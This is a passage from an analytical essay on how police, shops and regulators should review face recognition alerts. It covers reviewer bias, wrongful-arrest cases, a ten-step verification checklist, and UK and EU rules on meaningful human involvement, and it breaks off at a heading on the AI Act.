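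Suppose a system sends 100 false alerts, and each reviewer, working alone, wrongly approves 20% of them. The first reviewer approves 20. If the second judges those independently, he approves 20% of them, so four get through. If he always follows the first reviewer, all 20 get through and the second review has no effect. If he copies half the time and judges independently the other half, 12 get through.

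The table adds the 18 true alerts from the earlier example, of which each reviewer passes 90%.

| | Judges independently | Copies half the time | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts that get through | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| True alerts that get through | 14.6 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Share right after both reviews | 78% | 56% | 45% |

Independence has a price, since it loses one or two more true alerts than copying does. In return, officers approach 16 fewer innocent people.

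Experiments give good reason to expect reviewers to copy the answer they are shown. Howard and colleagues' volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, yet labels from either source swayed them equally. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned what a fictional super-recogniser had decided, and their own decisions leaned the same way. Participants who were good at recognising faces were not measurably less influenced, so choosing a more skilled second reviewer won't solve the problem if that reviewer knows the first one's decision.

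Many procedures reveal an earlier verdict without stating it. At UK ports, for example, the immigration officer knows that he receives only images a police officer has already accepted. To hide the police officer's verdict from him, the system would have to send both officers every alert or mix some rejected ones into his queue. With the first option, the second reviewer in the example would have to check all 118 alerts instead of the 36 that the first reviewer passed.

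Even then, more than four false alerts would probably get through, because the same lookalikes tend to fool both reviewers. If half of the 20 that fooled the first reviewer also fool the second, ten get through.

### Arranging the review so that the answer comes late

The screen can enforce the examiners' rule of studying the probe image first by showing the passer-by alone for a few seconds and asking the reviewer which features are clear enough to compare. None of these experiments tested this step, and their results conflict on whether poor images make bias worse. Barragan and colleagues found more bias with masked faces, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found no significant difference between strong and weak video evidence. The step is still worth taking because it adds only a few seconds.

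Next, he should record his own judgement of the two faces, with his confidence, before he sees a score. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the system could then reveal the score and let him change his answer, as long as it keeps both versions. Many participants in Hua and colleagues' study also answered first and still abandoned correct answers, so recording a judgement doesn't prevent the bias. But the record lets a supervisor see when an officer who now feels certain was only guessing before the score appeared, and ask for more evidence.

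This arrangement also keeps most of the score's usefulness. An alert just above the threshold is generally more likely to be false than one far above it. The software could automatically send alerts near the threshold to a second reviewer, along with some higher-scoring ones so that he can't guess why he received them.

Background information about a candidate should go to whoever decides what to do, not to the person who compares the faces. A past conviction has no bearing on whether two faces match. But if the candidate was in prison on the day of the crime, the investigator must know that before anyone makes an arrest.

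Shuffling a candidate list removes the influence of rank. In a fingerprint study that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers randomised the order of search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one. But shuffling also discards the information in a genuine ranking, and a tired reviewer may never look properly at the right face in a shuffled list of 50. Using a minimum score to keep the list short before shuffling it would avoid most of this problem.

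It is less clear how to lay out the candidate list. Stewart and Kukucka recommend showing candidates one at a time, as in research on eyewitness line-ups, so that people don't just pick the closest face. But Naser and colleagues found that when the right person was absent, people picked someone 28% of the time with a grid and about 40% of the time with two other layouts, one of which showed one face at a time. The difference between that layout and the grid fell just short of statistical significance. Their experiment is closer to a police search than an eyewitness line-up is, but an agency should test both layouts with its own staff.

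Even with these measures, the reviewer still knows that the software raised an alert. The only way to hide this is to mix in similar-looking pairs that the software did not match, and to tell reviewers that the queue contains them. This would also make mismatches less rare. In a live system with a handful of alerts an hour, reviewers have time for a few extra pairs, but these must never delay a real alert. When an investigator has days to decide, there is little excuse for leaving the extra pairs out.

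Caseload limits have less direct support than one might expect. Fysh and Bindemann report that one officer may have to watch up to seven passport gates at once, and that people match faces much less accurately when handling several at a time. But requiring reviewers to spend, say, a minute on each alert would not necessarily help, since people with no time limit usually answer within five or six seconds. In Naser and colleagues' study, people who opened more side-by-side comparisons were slightly less accurate, perhaps because those who were struggling opened more. Handling one alert at a time is better supported than a minimum time, and so are regular breaks, since people miss more mismatches late in a long session.

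The reviewer also needs to be able to reject a match without being punished for it. Accepting and rejecting should take the same number of clicks and require the same written reasons. Managers shouldn't discipline a reviewer for rejecting an alert that later proves right if the notes show a reasonable doubt, and they shouldn't measure a reviewer's performance by arrests or ejections. None of the experiments tested these protections, because their participants had nothing to lose by disagreeing with the machine. A guard who has to explain to his supervisor why he let a flagged customer in has a reason to agree with the system, and changing the screen won't remove that reason.

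## What to check outside the images before acting

A reviewer who compares two faces carefully, without seeing the score, can still be fooled by a lookalike. The evidence that would expose the mistake is usually outside the images, for example in a driving licence or a bank record showing where the person was that day. In several American cases the police could have obtained such evidence before the arrest, and in some they already had it.

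### Evidence that only repeats the match

Corroboration has to be independent of the match. To test this, an investigator can ask how likely the new evidence would be if the software had picked the wrong person. Evidence that would turn up almost as often for an innocent lookalike as for the culprit adds very little.

Photo line-ups often fail this test. Police show a witness the candidate's picture among pictures of known innocent people, called fillers. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, explains that officers choose fillers who look like the candidate, while the software chose the candidate because he looks like the culprit. The candidate therefore probably looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and the witness picks him for that resemblance, as the software did.

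Take the earlier system, with 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, and suppose that a witness picks the culprit 70% of the time when he is in the line-up. If the police had found an innocent suspect through, say, a mistaken tip, the witness might pick him only 5% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds that the police have the right man by 14. But if software chose the innocent man for his resemblance, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.4. Starting from 15%, the chance that the police have the right man rises to 72% in the first case and 20% in the second. (I.e. the same answer from the same witness can be strong evidence or almost none. The percentages are invented.)

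The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition searches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up, so a confident witness is poor protection against a false match. The count doesn't measure how often such line-ups go wrong, because it leaves out the cases where the witness was right.

A fairer line-up would use fillers who look as much like the culprit as the candidate does. Police could take them from the same candidate list after ruling out each of them as the culprit. A witness would then pick an innocent candidate about as often as any one filler. This takes a lot of work, and an investigator with time for it probably also has time to look for better evidence.

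The line-up in Robert Williams's case was weaker still. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 over a theft from a watch shop and held him for about 30 hours. The security contractor who had picked him out had seen the theft only in the shop's footage, so the identification was based on the same recording as the software's match.

Other facts can support a match less than they seem to. A candidate's criminal record is weak evidence if the search used a custody database, because everyone in it has been arrested. Nervousness is also weak evidence, since an innocent person may well be nervous when an officer accuses him of a crime.

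An address near the scene is more useful, but its value depends on how the investigator found it. Suppose one person in 200 in a national database lives near the scene of a burglary. If the top-ranked candidate lives there, that is good evidence. But if the investigator goes through 50 candidates looking for a local man, there is a 22% chance of finding at least one even when all 50 are innocent.

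### Documents in another name

In September 2023, a face recognition system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged truck driver Jason Killinger as a "100% match" for a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on its property. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a Nevada driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Police officer Richard Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and confirm his identity with fingerprints. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

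Witnesses disagree about how often the casino's alerts were wrong. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director testified that about 10% were wrong, while a former guard said in a sworn declaration that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were false. The guard also said that up to a dozen false alerts a day had scores of 100%, some for people who looked nothing like the person on the list.

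Killinger's documents should have outweighed the alert, whether the director's figure or the guard's is right. Before anyone looked in his wallet, the odds that an alert was correct were 9 to 1 on the director's figure and even on the guard's. Almost every wrongly flagged guest who carries documents will have them in his own name. Suppose that one banned guest in 100 would carry a convincing set in a false name, which seems a high estimate for someone banned for falling asleep. The documents then divide the odds by 100, so the chance that Killinger was the banned man falls to about 8% on the director's figure and 1% on the guard's.

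Jager suspected that Killinger had conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department to get the licence. That would explain the documents, but it needs evidence of its own, and a detective who later reviewed the arrest found none. She also watched body-camera footage of the banned man receiving his trespass notice and saw that he and Killinger were different people.

Killinger's lawyers say Jager admitted in January 2026 testimony that the arrest should never have happened and that such an arrest required corroboration. The officer's admission is not a court finding against the city. The casino has settled, and Killinger has asked the judge to hold the city liable without a trial.

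The sergeant was right that fingerprints would be independent evidence, but he was wrong to use an arrest to get them. An officer who is unsure whether he has the right man should use a check that doesn't involve locking the man up, such as asking the licensing agency about the number on the card. The sergeant could also have told Killinger to leave the casino, which would still have been unfair but much less harmful than an arrest.

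Identity documents can be false, and many people don't carry any. In England, people have no general duty to carry identification or give their name to the police, so an officer shouldn't count a refusal as support for the match.

Close relatives are a harder case. In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Met's live face recognition system matched Shaun Thompson to his brother. By Thompson's account, officers held him for more than 20 minutes and demanded his fingerprints even though he showed them identity documents.

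Brothers who look alike may also share a surname and an address, so an officer who checks only those details can easily confirm a match to the wrong brother. A first name and date of birth will normally distinguish them. The officer on the street therefore needs the full details of the watchlist entry as well as the picture.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy as a whole in the High Court, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court ruled in April 2026, and the Met was still using the cameras that autumn. Whether the officers at London Bridge gave Thompson's documents enough weight is a separate question.

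### Where the person was

In July 2025, federal marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of a series of bank thefts. Wilkins reports in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest* that bank records later showed she had been about 1,200 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges and released her on Christmas Eve, after more than five months in jail.

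Living far from the crime doesn't by itself clear a suspect, who may have travelled. But if police suspect a woman from Tennessee of robbing banks in North Dakota, they can look for evidence that she made the trip, such as a flight, a hotel booking or a card payment. They can also ask her. In Lipps's case, her own lawyer provided the decisive records after the arrest.

There may have been an earlier mistake with the photograph behind the match. According to Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, it was connected to a fake ID that the thief had used and was not a confirmed picture of the thief. If a thief puts somebody else's photograph on a fake ID, the software can match the photograph correctly and still lead the police to someone who has never been near the bank. Lipps also alleges that she didn't look like the woman in the surveillance footage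 and that no bank witness had identified her. No court has ruled on those claims yet.

In Dillon's case, police looked for evidence of this kind and then ignored it. In November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the man through face recognition and reported a "93% match" with Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

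The rest of this account comes from Dillon's complaint and gives only his side. The restaurant manager told the investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. O'Connell asked for three days of number plate records for Dillon's two vehicles, and no reader in the county had recorded either of them.

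Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. The plate records are fairly weak evidence, because a car can go unrecorded and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the readers would have recorded one of his vehicles if he had been there. Finding no record would then multiply the odds that he was there by 0.4, lowering a 15% chance to about 7%.

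The manager's remark that the suspect was a regular was much stronger evidence. Someone who lives 300 miles away can be a regular at a restaurant only if he keeps making the trip, and those trips would leave plenty of traces. She later picked Dillon from a line-up and said she was completely sure. Since she knew the suspect's face from earlier visits, her choice may have deserved more weight than that of a witness who had glimpsed a stranger once. But she knew his face because he was a regular, and that made Dillon an unlikely suspect. According to the complaint, O'Connell put her choice in his warrant application but left out her statement that the man was a regular.

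The ACLU also alleges that he never asked for older footage of the regular customer or for the restaurant's mobile ordering records, although the suspect seems to have ordered by phone or online. Those records might have cleared Dillon and given the police the suspect's name.

### Differences the software did not weigh

An officer who meets a suspect can see his height, build, scars and tattoos, most of which a face search ignores. *The Face of Criminality*, a law review article, reports that Williams held the picture of the thief next to his own face, and an officer said that the computer must have got it wrong. The two men had nothing in common except that both were large Black men. The same article says that an independent investigation would have revealed obvious physical differences between the real suspect and Michael Oliver, another man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested.

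Dillon says he told O'Connell about a scar that runs from his hairline to his nose. A scar might not have shown up in the pictures used in the search, which were apparently phone photographs of a computer screen, with the man's face turned away and partly in shadow. But the police also had the original video. If it clearly showed the suspect's forehead without a scar, he was not Dillon. If it didn't show his forehead, the scar couldn't rule Dillon out, and O'Connell needed other evidence.

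An officer should also ask how old a scar, tattoo or beard is before deciding anything, because it may be newer than the crime. A beard can grow in a month. However, a recent change can't explain why a man is four inches shorter than the offender.

### Whether the list is right

A correct match can still get an innocent person into trouble, because the watchlist entry may be wrong. In 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave after Facewatch's system flagged her. The system had identified her correctly, but her watchlist entry accused her of stealing toilet rolls she had paid for. Comparing the faces more carefully would not have revealed the error, and checking her driving licence would only have made a guard more confident in the alert.

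A guard needs to know who added a watchlist entry, when, and on what evidence. An entry that was correct when it was added can be out of date by the time the person walks past a camera. Courts withdraw warrants, bans expire, and missing people come home. Before an arrest, an officer should check the current record with the control room or the court instead of relying on the copy that the cameras use.

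Even a correct and current entry may not justify the action the officer plans. The man in Victoria, for example, was listed because of court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. In the Reno case, a policing expert working for Killinger argues that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man, though the court may disagree. It is still worth asking what an entry permits before any alert arrives, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the face matches. If the listed instruction is to ask the person to leave, the entry gives an officer no grounds for an arrest, even when the officer is certain of the match.

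### A match is a lead

Under most police policies on face recognition, a match is a lead for investigators and is not enough for an arrest. In the United States, police generally need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A match shows only that someone resembles the person in a picture, as an innocent lookalike also would.

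A federal court applied this reasoning in November 2026, in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the ruling in detail. In August 2024, a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's cameras through face recognition, which linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was Osorio's, for reasons nobody recorded.

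Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

In his sworn application for the warrant, Kilmer said that he had found Osorio's photograph with "investigative tools" and compared it with the video, and that the two men matched. He left out that the tool was face recognition and that he had done nothing else to connect Osorio with the bank. He also left out his department's policy, which did not allow officers to establish probable cause from a face match without further investigation. Because of these omissions, the judge who issued the warrant had no way of knowing to ask about the match.

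Osorio sued, and Kilmer asked the court to rule for him on the written claims alone. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. An officer who arrests someone on a valid warrant normally has a complete defence, but he loses it if he obtained the warrant by knowingly or recklessly misleading the court about something that mattered. An omission matters if the court would have refused the warrant had it known the missing facts. Only the matching photographs tied Osorio to the crime. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as finding "good reason" to think the warrant would have been refused if Kilmer had disclosed all the relevant facts.

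Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier case had forbidden an arrest based only on face recognition. Meredith answered that earlier rulings against using unreliable evidence and misleading a judge were enough to establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have known better even without them. He compared blindly trusting the software to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, which passer-by robbed a bank.

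The comparison is unfair to the software, as Meredith partly conceded when he called it probably more reliable than the toy. A good algorithm narrows millions of people down to a few plausible ones. But the legal point holds even if the software is useful, because a detective still has to find out whether a lead is right.

At this stage, the judge had to accept Osorio's version of the facts. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still get immunity if evidence shows that he did more than the lawsuit claims.

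A similar omission came up in Ohio. A detective investigating a murder wrote in a search warrant application that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert, but did not mention face recognition, according to *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief in the case by NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. The face recognition search had returned pictures of several people. The trial judge threw out the evidence and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. An appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, it sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether the detective had made false statements deliberately or recklessly, or whether the rest of the application was strong enough. The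 appeal court did not hold that the application was honest.

### Why the rule alone is not enough

Officers in Florence and Jacksonville Beach both worked under policies that called a match a lead. The rule didn't prevent either arrest.

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face recognition database used by police across Florida, blamed the officer in Dillon's case. In its response to his original lawsuit, it called the failure "a people problem", said that results are never "matches", and pointed out that it required Jacksonville Beach to send its officers for training before they used the system. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports the response and largely agrees with it, but adds that police departments nationwide have the same problem. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful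 arrest* (2026), Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer for Dillon, said that blame extended beyond the officer to poor training and the lack of any technical barrier against low-quality pictures.

What officers do depends partly on the information they are given. The sheriff is right that software didn't apply for the warrant, and an officer who ignores a plate search he ordered himself would probably misuse any tool. But O'Connell allegedly received an email about a "93% match" that didn't include a warning that it was only a lead, mention other candidates or describe the quality of the picture. It came from the Jacksonville sheriff's office, not from Pinellas, whose sheriff is no longer a defendant in the amended complaint. Under Jacksonville Beach policy, officers were supposed to make their own identification, but the ACLU says the policy included no steps for doing so. If many officers in different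 places make the same mistake, it is reasonable to change the procedure as well as blame the officers.

A policy that forbids arrests based "solely" on a match also has a gap, because police can easily satisfy it with a line-up, which may only repeat the match. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Software had matched her picture to video from a petrol station, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. The police later admitted she was the wrong person. White reported in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that a judge called her arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. So, in at least one court, a line-up built on a false match can be enough to protect the officer who relied on it, even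 if it is poor evidence.

In 2024 Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed to new rules that close this gap for its own police. Officers may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a result followed by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can put him in a line-up. Indiana also bars arrests based only on a match and a line-up, and under Washington state's statute a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause.

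The Detroit version is better because it specifies what an officer needs and when he needs it. But if the only evidence of a robbery is a video and a victim's memory, the police may have identified the right man and be unable to arrest him. I think that drawback is worth accepting because such a line-up proves so little, but someone who puts more weight on solving robberies could reasonably disagree.

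### Names and number plates

Banks face the same problem when a customer shares a name with someone on a sanctions list. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, publishes steps for checking these matches. The bank first checks which list the name came from, because questions about a match on another list should go to whoever keeps that list. It then checks that both names refer to the same kind of entity, since an individual customer can't be a listed ship or company. If only one part of a longer name matches, such as the surname, the match isn't valid.

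If the name still matches after those steps, the bank compares the full entry with everything it knows about the customer, including date and place of birth, nationality, address and passport number. If much of this information is missing, the bank has to collect it. It calls OFAC only when several details agree.

Failing to compare personal details can affect many people. TransUnion, an American credit bureau, once flagged customers as possible matches with the sanctions list after comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez found out he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car in 2011. Checking dates of birth would have cleared many of the more than 8,000 people who joined the resulting class action.

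Number plate alerts are easier to check because an officer can read the plate himself. He should check that every character, the plate's state or country, and the vehicle's make and colour match the entry. Then he should ask the control room whether the entry is still current.

The order of the checks matters. In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. The control room correctly confirmed that the plate with the 7 belonged to a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a grey truck. Nobody had properly read the plate on the Lexus before officers stopped Green at gunpoint. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

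Unlike a license plate or passport, a face has no characters or number to read, so an officer can't settle a face match just by looking more closely. The officer has to get equivalent details from the person or from records. Even a correct plate match identifies the car but not the driver.

The Treasury's steps are worth copying because the bank knows what to do at each one if the answer is no or information is missing. Police and shops can use similar steps for face recognition matches.

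### The checks in order

The checks below start with those that don't involve the person. In a live deployment, officers should complete the first five before approaching the person. If there is no time for all of them, the officer should choose a milder action, because a short conversation needs less evidence than an arrest.

1. Check that both images are good enough to compare and fall within the conditions the organisation tested. If they don't, stop, unless there is a better picture or other evidence.

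2. Find out where the probe image came from and whether it really shows the person you are looking for. If nobody knows, seek more evidence, because even a correct match may lead to the wrong person.

3. Compare the features that both images show, before looking at the score. If there is a clear difference that age, angle or lighting can't explain, stop. If too little is visible, seek more.

4. Check that the watchlist entry is correct and current. If it is wrong or has expired, stop and get it removed. If you can't confirm it in time, do no more than talk to the person.

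5. Check that the entry authorises what you intend to do. If it doesn't, take only the milder action that it allows.

6. Ask who the person is, and compare their documents, date of birth and visible features with the entry. If these point to somebody else, let the person go, unless you have specific evidence that the documents are false. If there are no documents, seek another way to check.

7. If the match came from an investigation, find out where the person was at the time of the crime. If an alibi holds up, stop. If you don't know where they were, seek more before any arrest. (Where a valid warrant already names the person, confirming their identity is enough, and you can go to step 9.)

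8. Look for evidence that links the person to the crime and doesn't come from the match. If there is none, keep investigating, and don't arrest the person or put them in a line-up.

9. Tell whoever approves the action that the name came from face recognition, how good the image was, and what evidence points the other way. If any of this is missing from a warrant application, hold it back until it is there.

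10. Choose the mildest action that will do the job. If new evidence contradicts the match after you have acted, stop and release the person straight away.

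## What the law counts as meaningful review

A guard could skip most of those ten checks and still meet some laws' standard for meaningful review. Nearly all the laws described here call for a reviewer with the power to reject the machine's answer. They differ on when the reviewer must act and what he must know, and none clearly requires anyone to tell him how often the alerts are right.

### The British test

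Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, Britain's general data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added this rule, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The rule applies only to significant decisions, which have a legal effect on someone or affect them about as seriously.

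A shop that tells a customer to leave may have made a significant decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, suggests considering the effect on the person's reputation and access to essential services, among other things. A customer turned away by the only pharmacy in town has a good case that the decision was significant, but one turned away by a gift shop probably doesn't, unless the staff called him a thief in front of his neighbours.

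For most personal data, an organisation may leave a significant decision to software if it informs the person and lets them respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The law gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people, as in face recognition. Software alone may make a significant decision using such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and a contract or a law provides the basis.

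A suspected shoplifter is unlikely to consent, so unless a law authorises the shop to act on the software's result alone, a person has to be meaningfully involved in any significant decision. A fraud alert on a claim for a stolen phone usually involves no specially protected data, so an insurer could let software refuse the claim, then offer a human review.

The ICO's draft sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

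1. review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
2. be able to influence the outcome
3. have the discretion and authority to change the decision
4. have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
5. take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If a guard checks one alert in ten and the shop acts on all of them, the other nine decisions are solely automated. The review also has to come before the decision affects the person, so a guard who studies the photographs after the customer has left is too late. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

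The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring knowledge of the system's reliability. A guard can't really understand the risk of acting on an alert without knowing how often alerts are wrong, and a court might accept that argument. But the draft doesn't require a figure. A shop could tell its guards that the system works less well in poor light and claim to have explained its limitations, even if the guards don't know whether 19 in 20 alerts are right or only 1 in 20.

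One of the ICO's examples leaves the same gap. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement but doesn't say whether the manager checked that the clock was right. If it ran ten minutes fast, the manager could review the data carefully and still conclude that an employee who had arrived on time was late.

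The criteria may still change. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO indicated the final version would follow that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming", so the criteria were probably still in draft then.

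The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. Mondaq expects the code to take effect no earlier than 2027, and courts will have to take it into account. Ministers can make regulations that define which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

Organisations need clarity about what counts as meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they put it into practice inconsistently. Adding a person to the process doesn't by itself make the involvement meaningful, a point the ICO's advertising report also makes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

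### Separate rules for the police

The 2025 Act also rewrote the parallel rules for British police. The test is again whether there was meaningful human involvement, but it applies only to decisions with an adverse effect, such as an arrest.

In some cases the police may do the review afterwards, when the suspect may already be in custody. A force can skip the usual safeguards if they would, for example, prejudice an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and a person takes a meaningful part in the reconsideration.

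This exception is of limited use for face recognition. It lifts the duty to inform the suspect and let him contest the decision, but a separate section restricts solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. The police would still need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. A number plate normally isn't sensitive data, so a later review could be enough for an automated decision based on a plate alert.

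The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A ceremonial review, in which an official could reject decisions but never does, would therefore pass.

None of these sections mentions error rates. Data protection law does require police forces to use accurate data and take steps to find and remove bias (ICO, *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). But those duties fall on the force, which could test its system thoroughly and never show the results to the officer who checks the alerts.

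The High Court hasn't settled what counts as meaningful review. Biometric Update reported that on 21 April 2026 the court dismissed Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo's challenge to the Met, finding that the force's revised policy put sufficient legal limits on live facial recognition. But a policy can limit where the police use the cameras and whom they look for, and still leave officers poorly equipped to judge an alert.

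Parliament may add to the current law. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* described the law the police now rely on as a patchwork of common law, data protection law and human rights law. In November 2026 the government promised a specific law, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The police would have one legal code and businesses another, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the framework will also cover other public bodies.

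Two weeks later the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office has estimated that new laws would take about two years to pass.

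Much will depend on which requirements go into the Act and which go into the codes. The ICO warned that regulators usually can't enforce a code directly and have to rely on the legislation behind it. If the requirement that officers know a system's error rate appeared only in a code, a force that ignored it might not have broken the law. Tests for bias wouldn't solve this problem, because a system that is equally unreliable for everyone could pass them.

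### Token review in the European Union

The EU GDPR has a stricter default than the British version. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automatic driver suspensions, though Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026).

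The word "meaningful" comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in final form in 2018, not from Article 22 itself. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't escape the rule with a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Reviewers also may not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the same restriction in earlier British guidance.

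That last test is hard to apply to an accurate system. If 99.4% of alerts are right, a careful reviewer and one who isn't looking could accept almost the same share of them. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need to see how each handles false alerts.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made the rule harder to avoid in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored customers for lenders. The court ruled that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A similar argument could apply to a company that sends alerts to shops, if guards nearly always follow them. The court has not ruled on that, and a shop could answer that its guards make their own comparison.

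### When five matches in six are wrong

The Court of Justice looked more closely at human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, decided in June 2022), a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the rules on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking details to a national passenger information unit. Software compares these details with police databases and with criteria intended to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must then review each match individually.

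In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that the system had wrongly matched at least five out of every six people it identified. The court concluded that the system's suitability for its purpose depended essentially on this review working properly.

So the review was part of what made the system lawful, and an ordinary reviewer might not be accurate enough to support that conclusion. Suppose one match in six is right, and the reviewer from the earlier example passes 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. Out of 60 matches, he would pass 9 of the 10 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones, so only about 47% of the matches he passes would be right.

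The court allowed the scheme to continue but interpreted the directive strictly. Each unit has to give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The reviewers also have to check that the automated process didn't discriminate. If the review leaves no reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority that receives the result has to prefer the reviewer's conclusion where relevant.

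The unit also has to document its processing, including the individual reviews, so that it and others can check that the processing was lawful.

The court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human involvement. It reasoned that it might be impossible to work out why such a system had produced a match, which would leave the reviewer with little to check. Face recognition has a related problem, because an officer can compare two faces but can't see why the algorithm gave them a high score. However, the judgment is about passenger data and doesn't ban opaque face recognition.

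The court also did not expressly require reviewers to know the error rate. But it relied on that rate when it decided how much the review had to achieve, and the same reasoning gives reviewers good reason to want the figure. Reviewers must also check for discrimination, but an official who looks at a single passenger can't tell whether the system flags one group too often, so the unit would have to show her results from many passengers.

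The five-in-six figure is encouraging in one way, because it means reviewers rejected many bad matches. But it leaves out the ones they missed.

### The AI Act and the two-person rule

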